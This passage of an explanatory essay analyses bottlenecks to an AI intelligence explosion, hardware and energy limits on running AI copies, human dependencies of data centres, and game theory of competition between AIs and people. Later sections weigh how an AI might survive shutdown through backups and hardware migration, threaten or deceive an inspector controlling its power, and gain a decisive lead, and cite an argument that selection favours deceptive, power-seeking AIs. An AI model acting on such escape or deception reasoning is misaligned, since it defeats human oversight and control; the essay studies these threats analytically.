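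Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Some AI research is also easier to check than the rest. Engineers find out almost at once whether a change makes a program run faster, but they may have to train a large model to find out whether a new design is better. AI may therefore improve quickly at work that is easy to check, then slow down for lack of progress on work that is harder to check.

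Benchmarks probably exaggerate AI's progress on work that is hard to check, because their designers favour tasks that a computer can mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Both measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The true gap could be smaller because, as Naam discusses, some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

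### An intelligence explosion on the same computers

Abundant thinking could matter most in AI research, because the results can make thinking even more abundant. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly makes itself smarter by improving its algorithms, without new chips or data centres. This would be faster and harder to govern than an explosion that required building factories.

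Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when this could happen. They let A stand for the quality of the algorithms and write its rate of improvement as

θ × A^φ × F^λ.

F is research effort, which combines thinking and compute through the formula above, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Once AI can do everything a human researcher can, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so thinking grows in proportion to A.

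Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7. If thinking can easily replace compute (σ above 1), F eventually grows in proportion to A, and the rate of improvement grows as A^1.2. Each doubling of A then takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, so something it leaves out would have to slow them down. If thinking and compute are complements (σ below 1), F reaches a ceiling because the compute is fixed. Each doubling then takes about 41% longer than the last, and the explosion ends. It could continue only if φ were above 1, but in that case a fixed number of human researchers could also have caused one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

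They estimate σ from how AI companies have responded to prices. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. This gives a σ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

But experiments on the largest models also became more expensive as those models grew. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, rather than on the amount of compute. This gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is close enough to zero to be a chance result. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

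The data are too weak to decide between these versions. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was always a third of their training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong fraction wouldn't affect the result if the true fraction stayed the same, but could distort it badly if the true fraction changed over time. The assumption also means that the number of large experiments never changes in the second version. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for 2024, in which experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs used 10%.

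The first result also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculate it another way, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. It is close enough to 1 that the true value could easily be above it. Even if 0.89 were exactly right, the ceiling on research effort in the equal-weights example would be about 270 times the starting level. That might not allow an endless explosion, but it could still allow a very large burst of progress.

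### Algorithms that need large computers

Some improvements show their full value only in large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. At 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations of training, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match the transformer's performance. At 3 × 10¹⁶, it needed 26 times as much. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations, a scale typical of large models in the early 2020s, gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, although this goes five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

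An AI researcher with only a small computer might dismiss an idea that would be very valuable in a large model. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula. If T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. When T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A above 10 has no effect unless T also increases.

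They also reply that companies have been buying more compute every year, so researchers have had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that use a fixed amount well. They have already made some progress of this kind. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That is a gain of about 2.5 times a year at a fixed level of performance.

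Better data can also reduce the compute needed for training. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a model trained on the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. But somebody had to train BERT first, so this is weaker evidence that AI can keep becoming more capable without large training runs than that it can be trained with less compute. Davidson thinks a shortage of data wouldn't stop a software intelligence explosion.

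### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the argument about σ by measuring the whole feedback loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and that in the past doubling research effort has roughly doubled the efficiency of algorithms. So the loop can keep accelerating without more people or compute if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

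Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point raises productivity by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The clearest evidence on productivity comes from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that whole gain came with the 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, a little over half of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

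Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and puts the loop at a fifth to a tenth of the strength it would need to sustain itself. With the other numbers in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation unchanged, that would mean AI had made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. So the two estimates differ largely because nobody knows how much AI speeds up research, and self-reports are a poor measure of it.

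The calculation also averages over a period of rapid change, so a loop can be too weak to sustain itself on average even if it is strong enough by the end. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that better data could change his conclusion.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released data that might show the loop getting stronger. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predicted a sample of the company's own code. It argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text.

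The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that you calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token and averaging the results. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change (from 50% to 51%, for example) and by about 17% a year after it.

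AI that speeds up research could produce a break like this, but so could more ordinary causes. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it gained two years of improvements by human researchers at once and could also use available but unused compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, which fits this explanation. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up.

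Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which OpenAI's chart doesn't show. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs. Training compute is the most important missing number for the argument about bottlenecks, because larger training runs would be evidence that progress still depends on compute.

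Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, mostly because of later training, while their loss hardly changed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of capability show no break in the trend. METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use the extra tokens in longer answers.

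### Bottlenecks that delay and bottlenecks that stop

Genewein and colleagues point out that growth which speeds itself up can't continue forever in a finite world. It usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising faster and faster until some shortage slows it down. Nobody knows at what point a shortage would slow AI that improves itself. What happens next depends on whether the scarce input can grow or be replaced.

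In the example with σ at 0.5, a millionfold rise in thinking only doubled output because the equipment stayed the same. If the equipment doubles every year, output will too, and after ten years it will be about 2,000 times its level before the rise in thinking. The bottleneck still limits how fast output grows, but it doesn't stop growth. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could happen. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make the AI more capable. This loop is slower than the software-only loop because someone has to make and install the chips.

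Several other bottlenecks look more like delays. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI companies could deal with a shortage of good data by training models on their own experience in simulations and the real world. Tasks that still need people will become more valuable, which will encourage companies to automate them.

A bottleneck stops progress along a route when the scarce input can neither grow nor be replaced. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's maximum speed, no programmer can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. If a fire has destroyed the only copies of a set of letters, a historian can't collect more. The efficiency of learning algorithms must have a limit too, but nobody knows where it is. One estimate extends a formula that links a model's performance to its size and the amount of data it learns from. The formula implies that the ideal brain would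 be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years, but Tillman doubts that it holds that far.

Genewein and colleagues describe four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: building larger systems, finding a new approach, combining many AIs into a group, and having AI improve itself. Developers could follow several at once, so one blocked route need not stop progress. But a shortage of chips would slow work on both larger systems and larger groups. A new approach that needed much less compute could avoid the shortage, though finding it might require experiments that need the same chips.

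A delay can matter as much as a permanent limit if the goal has a deadline. A courier with two hours to deliver a parcel gains nothing from a plane that arrives the next day. An AI that needs three years to build laboratories faces a temporary resource constraint, but its rivals and human opponents will have the same three years to prepare.

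## Which resource limits on animals also apply to AI systems

How soon an AI could gain the resources it lacks depends partly on what it takes to run one and to make another. An animal needs food, a working body and years to grow, and a better brain can leave it with fewer resources for its young. Some of these limits don't apply to an AI, which doesn't eat or raise young, but others take a different form, because it runs on chips that somebody has to make, power and cool.

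| Constraint on animals | What becomes of it in an AI system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | It needs electricity whenever it runs, but can stop and restart without harm | Unchanged |
| Body | It needs chips, cooling and cables, and can't repair them itself | Replaced |
| Brain size | It has no skull or gut to limit it, but more memory and thought still cost more | Weakened |
| Reproduction | Copying takes under a minute, but each copy needs chips to run on | Replaced |
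| Development | Training takes months, but every copy shares the result | Weakened |
| Lifespan | It can move to new hardware when the old hardware wears out | Gone |
| Loss of learning at death | It can save its records, but turning them into skill takes more training | Weakened |

### Energy and brain size

Like an animal, an AI cannot run without energy. AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Genewein and colleagues note that analog machines, which compute with continuously varying quantities instead of ones and zeros, could in principle use less energy than digital ones.

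Shortages harm an AI less than an animal, though. An animal has to feed its brain even in the worst month of the year, but an operator can save the AI's memory to disk, switch off the power and resume a month later with nothing lost. This is useful to a business that wants to run its machines when electricity is cheap, but less useful to an AI in a conflict, because a halted system can't do anything until someone restarts it.

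Size limits AI systems much less than it limits animals. A mammal's skull has to fit through its mother's pelvis at birth, and its brain competes with its other organs for energy, whereas a company that wants a larger model can buy more chips. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages that grow with the hardware. A larger system can hold more in its working memory and memorise more; current models have memorised large parts of the internet. It can also read faster, and today's models read several books in seconds. Finally, it can think faster, either by finishing each step sooner or by following many lines of thought at once.

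Using more memory still reduces how fast chips can write text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculates this effect for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the chips have to read them all from memory for every step of writing, although one reading serves many users at once. Each user's own text takes up additional memory. When the input grows 16-fold, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, the same chips write only about a fortieth as many tokens per second.

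Fast input may also have a drawback. Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that people communicate so slowly that they have had to build compact inner models of the world and of each other. He thinks a machine without this limit might never form such models. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to learn human abstractions to some degree, but they say they don't know whether that is enough.

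### How many instances one data centre can run

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, estimates the power capacity of Colossus 2's computers at 946 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

We can estimate how many AIs that could run from Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6. If every user gets at least 35 tokens a second, 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, or 500 million with inputs of 128,000. Long inputs are common when an AI works on a big task by itself.

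1. Epoch AI assumes racks of 72 chips, so 3.4 million chips fill about 47,000 racks. Each rack writes about 10,600 tokens a second with long inputs and 424,000 with short ones.
2. At 35 tokens a second for each instance (one running copy of the model), a rack can run about 300 instances with long inputs or 12,100 with short ones.
3. A rack of this kind draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so 946 megawatts is enough for about 7,300 racks.
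4. The whole site could therefore run about 2.2 million instances with long inputs, or 88 million with short ones.

Excluding cooling, this comes to about 430 watts per instance with long inputs and 11 watts with short ones. A human brain uses 20 watts, so an AI instance can use about half as much power as a brain with short inputs and about 20 times as much with long ones.

But a brain can't work without the rest of the body. A resting adult uses about 100 watts, and it takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week to fill one post round the clock. Together their bodies use 420 watts, almost the same as the instance with long inputs. That instance also writes about 26 words a second, far faster than anyone can talk.

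Kimi K2.6 isn't a superintelligence, or even one of the best models of 2026, and better models need more hardware. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough agents nonstop to match the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, using today's most capable models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the estimate is 8 billion.

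So a top agent needs 11 to 57 times as much hardware as a cheap one. If the same ratio applied to Kimi K2.6, a top agent on a long task would use 5 to 25 kilowatts, and Colossus 2 could run about 40,000 to 190,000 of them. Even 40,000 agents would outnumber the employees of most companies, and they could work around the clock. But hours worked are a poor measure of what an agent gets done, because the quality of its work varies.

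Nobody knows how much hardware a superintelligence would need. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies on 6% of its compute, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. At the forecast's rate of 500 words a second each, the copies would produce nearly nine times as much text as Colossus 2 could with Kimi K2.6 on long tasks. The forecast assumes much more efficient algorithms and chips specialised for running models.

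### Copying, training and backups

Copying an AI takes much less time than raising an animal. Kimi K2.6 is 500 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could transfer in 40 seconds, and the copy would start with everything the original had learned in training. Operators can also copy the memory of a task in progress, so that a hundred instances continue from the same point.

A copy of an AI system needs chips to run. If all the chips are busy, a new copy has to wait or take computing time from the others. Making the hardware is therefore the slow part of adding copies, whereas animal reproduction is slow because each new brain has to grow and learn skills.

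Training is the nearest thing an AI has to growing up, and it uses a lot of energy. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. On H100 chips working at a third of their full speed, that would use about 10¹⁵ joules. A person who uses 100 watts for 25 years uses about 8 × 10¹⁰ joules, so training Grok 4 used roughly as much energy as the bodies of 13,000 people use while growing up.

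A company only has to do this once, however. If the total is divided among 2.2 million instances, each one's share is less than 1% of what a single person needs. Large-brained mammals are slow to replace their losses, but an AI company that loses half its instances can restart them as soon as it has the hardware. Development still limits an AI that needs an ability its training didn't give it, because another round of training can take months, or longer if the skill requires slow practice in the real world.

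Old age needn't limit an AI. Chips wear out, but the same program can run on any sufficiently powerful computer. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI might even move to another computer while it is running, or move one part at a time. It would still need suitable hardware, and a backup in case someone deleted it.

Backups also protect the kind of knowledge that the Greenland Inuit lost when their older people died. An AI's records can outlast any one instance, and Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to share them. One instance can replay another's experiences, or identical instances can pool the small adjustments that training makes to their parameters, so that each also learns from the others' experiences.

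Sharing still takes time. One set of adjustments to a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes and would take 160 seconds to cross the same link. Genewein and colleagues also warn that watching someone else act may not be enough to learn how to decide. Suppose a doctor skips a test because the patient looks healthy, but doesn't write down the reason. An AI that learns from the notes may conclude that nobody needs the test.

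### Growth in chips and demand

The supply of AI hardware grows much faster than any population of large animals. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The human population grew by about 2% a year at its fastest, in the 1960s, a rate that would double it in 35 years.

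The capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Newer chips account for much of the difference, because agents depend heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. The record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

The computing needed for a given AI task is falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score is falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Competition between sellers can also lower prices, so the fall in price doesn't show exactly how much less hardware or energy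 a task needs.

Genewein and colleagues therefore use a more cautious estimate, in which the computing cost of a fixed task falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The amount of food an animal's brain needs, such as a guppy's, does not fall at anything like this rate.

Lower prices for running AI models help most with tasks that don't get harder over time. In a contest such as cyber-defence, Genewein and colleagues expect both attackers and defenders to spend more as prices fall, so an AI might still need the most expensive models to stay ahead. In such cases, growth in hardware matters more than the falling price of abilities that AI already has.

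Users can also take up new capacity as fast as companies install it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that people and businesses use has been growing about tenfold a year. If both trends continued, demand would roughly triple each year relative to supply. Smaller and more efficient models could meet much of the extra demand, and the demand figures are rough because they mix large models with small ones. Still, an AI trying to run a million more copies of itself would have to get the chips from somebody who already had a use for them. Animals face the same difficulty when their population catches up with the food supply.

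### What a data centre needs from people

An AI system does not have the limits of an animal's body, but it depends on a human economy to build and maintain its hardware. Unlike a wolf, which can heal itself and reproduce using the food it eats, a data centre cannot repair its own cooling pipes or build another data centre. Thousands of firms supply its chips, buildings and power lines.

The supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. By late 2025, chips designed by Nvidia provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Li and Bye treat the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip, as the bottleneck for making more AI hardware. Three companies make nearly all of this memory. A war or an earthquake near these companies' factories could hold up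 AI everywhere, though not equally. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip supply as the United States.

Losing the factories wouldn't stop existing machines, but how long they could run would depend on maintenance. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of them with little human help, but it couldn't replace broken chips. If 9% of a site's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after seven years.

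Electricity is a more urgent need. A site like Colossus 2 can't run for long on batteries, and its generators need fuel. If its operators or the government cut off the power, the whole site could shut down within hours or days. An AI with copies elsewhere would be harder to shut down, but those copies would need power too. If they all depended on the same grid, adding more copies there wouldn't protect the AI from losing that grid.

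Building a large site also takes a lot of money. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that spending on buildings and equipment at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their businesses within a few months. Further growth at this pace therefore depends on people being willing to lend or invest.

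Building data centres for AI also depends on the consent of the people who live nearby. On 3 November 2026, US voters went against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states proposing various restrictions on construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

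A limit on construction doesn't switch off a data centre that is already running, and a company that loses a vote in one town can apply in the next. But the results were so one-sided that towns probably share the same objections, which makes further applications less promising than if each town decided independently. These objections matter because, by Epoch AI's estimate, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A company could still build in a friendlier state or abroad, or offer to pay for the local power supply, so the votes are more likely to slow the growth of AI than to stop it.

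### Robots that build robots

Robots could remove many of these dependencies if they could build and maintain everything an AI needs, including more robots. They are a long way from that now, since people still make, install and repair them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, their number doubles about every eight years.

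In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect much faster growth once AI can do all the thinking. They estimate that AI could first raise physical output tenfold within a few years just by directing human workers better. Fully automated factories could then copy themselves about once a year using current physical technology. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

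At one doubling a year, 4.7 million robots would become 1.5 billion in a little over eight years. At the growth rate of 2024, that would take almost 70 years. The eight-year figure assumes that robots can make every part they need. If they can make everything except chips, the chip supply limits how fast they can multiply, just as it limits copies of an AI today.

Chip factories would be especially hard to double every year because each takes about three years to build. An industry that doubles annually grows eightfold in three years, so it would always need seven chip factories under construction for every one in operation. Robots working round the clock might build them faster, but somebody would first have to automate the production of the very precise machines inside the factories and the supply of pure chemicals and glass those machines need.

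Materials might limit AI systems less in the long run. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that very advanced technology could reduce most shortages to a shortage of energy. With enough energy, for example, a machine could recover metals scattered in rubbish dumps. But Pueyo notes that this may take an enormous amount of energy, and that computers rely on several increasingly scarce elements. Living things use common elements and recycle them, so Pueyo thinks it might remain cheaper to employ people than machines for some work.

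Heat would eventually limit growth on Earth even if energy were plentiful. People now use about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year and came from a source such as nuclear fusion, it would reach 1% of the absorbed sunlight in six years. That would heat the planet about as much as humanity's effect on the climate does today. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight the Earth would absorb anyway. An AI could tolerate a hotter planet better than people could, although its chips would be harder to cool.

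To manage without people, an AI would need fewer than 1.5 billion robots, just enough to keep some data centres running, supply them with power and replace the chips as they failed. In the meantime, a large store of spare parts might last for years. No one knows how small an industry could do this. Today's chip industry is huge partly because it serves billions of customers and makes new designs every year, and an AI that kept making one old design could manage with a much smaller industry. The first robots and factories would still have to come from an economy that people own.

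## Competition among AI systems and with people

An AI that needed factories or chips might have to compete for them with rival AIs. In a contest over one factory or one customer, an AI's success depends on how it compares with its rivals. Weather forecasting has no opponent, so a more intelligent forecaster does better. The Elo formula for chess predicts results using only the difference between two players' ratings, so two players rated 3500 can each expect half a point per game against the other, just as two players rated 1500 can.

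Suppose two sellers on the same street can buy drinks for $1 each, and 100 customers a day will pay up to $3 for one. A single seller would charge $3 and make $200 a day. With two sellers, each can win all the customers by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls to barely above $1 and neither makes much. Making both sellers ten times as intelligent wouldn't bring back the profit, unless they used their intelligence to stop competing.

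### The value of a game

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game is the result when both play perfectly. No player, however intelligent, can do better than this against a perfect opponent.

In one game, two players take turns removing one, two or three coins from a pile of 20, and whoever takes the last coin wins. The second player can always win by bringing the total taken in each round to four. If the first player takes one coin, for instance, the second takes three. The pile then falls to 16 after the first round, and to 12, 8, 4 and 0 after the following ones. A child who follows this strategy will beat a superintelligence that has to go first. But if the pile starts with 21 coins, the superintelligence can take one, leaving the child to move with 20, and win by the same strategy.

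Computer scientists have solved some larger games. In Connect Four, the first player can force a win by starting in the middle column. In 2007, after calculations that had begun in 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, so no future AI will beat their program.

Players can rely on the value of a game, meaning its result under perfect play, only if they can find the right moves. Leela beats many strong players after giving up its queen, although a perfect opponent would almost certainly beat it from that position. People can't play perfectly in a conflict as complicated as a war, so a superintelligence could do much better than the value of the game. People would be safer if they could simplify the conflict, as weaker chess players do when they trade pieces.

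### Hawks and doves

A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that arguments about AI rely too much on games like chess. Most real conflicts happen repeatedly, and both sides can lose. Stags, for example, often give way to a rival without a fight. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price explained such restraint with a model now called the Hawk-Dove game.

Two animals compete for a prize worth 2 points. A hawk fights for it, while a dove gives it up to a hawk and shares it with another dove. When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize, and the loser loses 4 points from injury. Each hawk therefore gets ½ × 2 − ½ × 4 = −1 point on average.

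| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| A dove gets | 0 | 1 |

If p is the share of hawks in the population, a hawk gets −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p on average, and a dove gets 1 − p. These are equal when p is ½. Hawks do better than doves and become more common when p is below ½, and they do worse and become rarer when it is above ½. The population therefore settles at half hawks, and the average animal gets ½ a point, although everyone would get 1 if they were all doves.

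Being a somewhat better fighter doesn't change this much. Suppose a cleverer hawk wins 60% of its fights with other hawks. It averages 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 per fight, so it would still do better to back down. An animal gains from fighting other hawks only if it wins more than two-thirds of the time.

The harm from losing matters more. As long as an injury does more harm than the prize is worth, the share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the harm, so a harm of 40 would leave only 5% hawks. If the harm falls below the value of the prize, hawks take over. An AI that can restart from a backup may have little to lose from a fight, which could make AIs more aggressive towards each other than stags are. But an AI that lost its chips in the fight would have no hardware to restart on.

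### How to beat a smarter driver

The same payoffs describe the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose the less intelligent driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while the other watches. The smarter driver can now either swerve and get 0 or crash and get −1, so the intelligent choice is to swerve, and the less intelligent driver wins.

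The reader who raised the Hawk-Dove game points out that some Cold War strategists wanted automatic retaliation because a threat to retaliate is hard to believe if the people in charge would gain nothing by doing so after an attack. Giving up a choice can therefore make an agent stronger. This qualifies Tarsney's result that extra options never hurt, which applies when no opponent is watching and responding.

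In a game of chicken, committing first works only if the other driver sees the commitment and believes it in time. A smarter driver might commit earlier or pretend not to have noticed. If both drivers throw away their steering wheels, they crash. People could still use this approach against an AI. For example, they could build a data centre whose power cuts out each night unless an inspector approves another day. Threatening the operators would be less useful, because they couldn't keep the power on by giving in. The AI might threaten or deceive the inspector instead.

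### How large a lead has to be

An AI could escape competition by gaining a decisive lead, an advantage over all rivals large enough to let it impose its will on them. To meet the strict standard in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018), the leader must have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. Takahashi argues that being slightly better at predicting opponents isn't enough, because the work needed to solve many problems grows exponentially with their size. If looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much computation, an AI with 1,000 times its rival's computing power can see only three steps further.

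Takahashi concludes that a leader would need orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else. This may underestimate the leader's chances, because practical problems are often much easier than the worst case and the leader only needs to answer moves its opponents can find. Takahashi also accepts that luck could give one agent a temporary lead, which would become permanent if the agent used it to gain resources too quickly for the others to catch up.

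The advantage from a head start depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every d months, an AI that is m months ahead is 2^(m/d) times as capable as its rival. A six-month lead therefore makes an AI 1.6 times as capable if capability doubles every nine months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

| Lead | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every month |
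|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 16 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 2.1 | 64 |
| 10 months | 2.2 | 3.5 | 1,024 |

In 2026 the leading AI companies are close in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October. Google was closer to the top than at any time since February.

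Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of how quickly other developers catch up. Epoch AI finds that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. By the measure in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The gap is wider in some areas. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, was about as good as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The LessWrong analysis *how far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and estimates a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can't tune a model to questions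 they haven't seen.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore complete tasks 1.74 times as long. If they can do work that takes a person 12 hours, open-weight models can do work that takes about seven. This advantage is useful to a business but far too small to let one AI overpower the rest.

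These comparisons leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released, so the true gaps could be larger. The gaps could also grow quickly if AI started to speed up AI research. At one doubling a month, today's four-month gap would mean a 16-fold difference, even if it stayed four months long. It might also get longer, because the leader would have better AI researchers than anyone else. Its rivals' best hope would then be to copy or steal its methods.

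### Will natural selection make AIs selfish?

Competition could also affect which kinds of AI survive. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more offspring than others. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans* (2023) that AI systems already meet all three. Models differ, new versions inherit much from old ones, and companies and armies keep the models that work best. Hendrycks expects this to favour AIs that are deceptive, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

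Even weak selection works quickly when generations are short. Suppose one AI in a thousand has a trait that lets it make 1% more copies per generation than the others. The trait will spread to half the population in about 700 generations. That would take more than 17,000 years in people, but less than two years in AIs that copied themselves every day.

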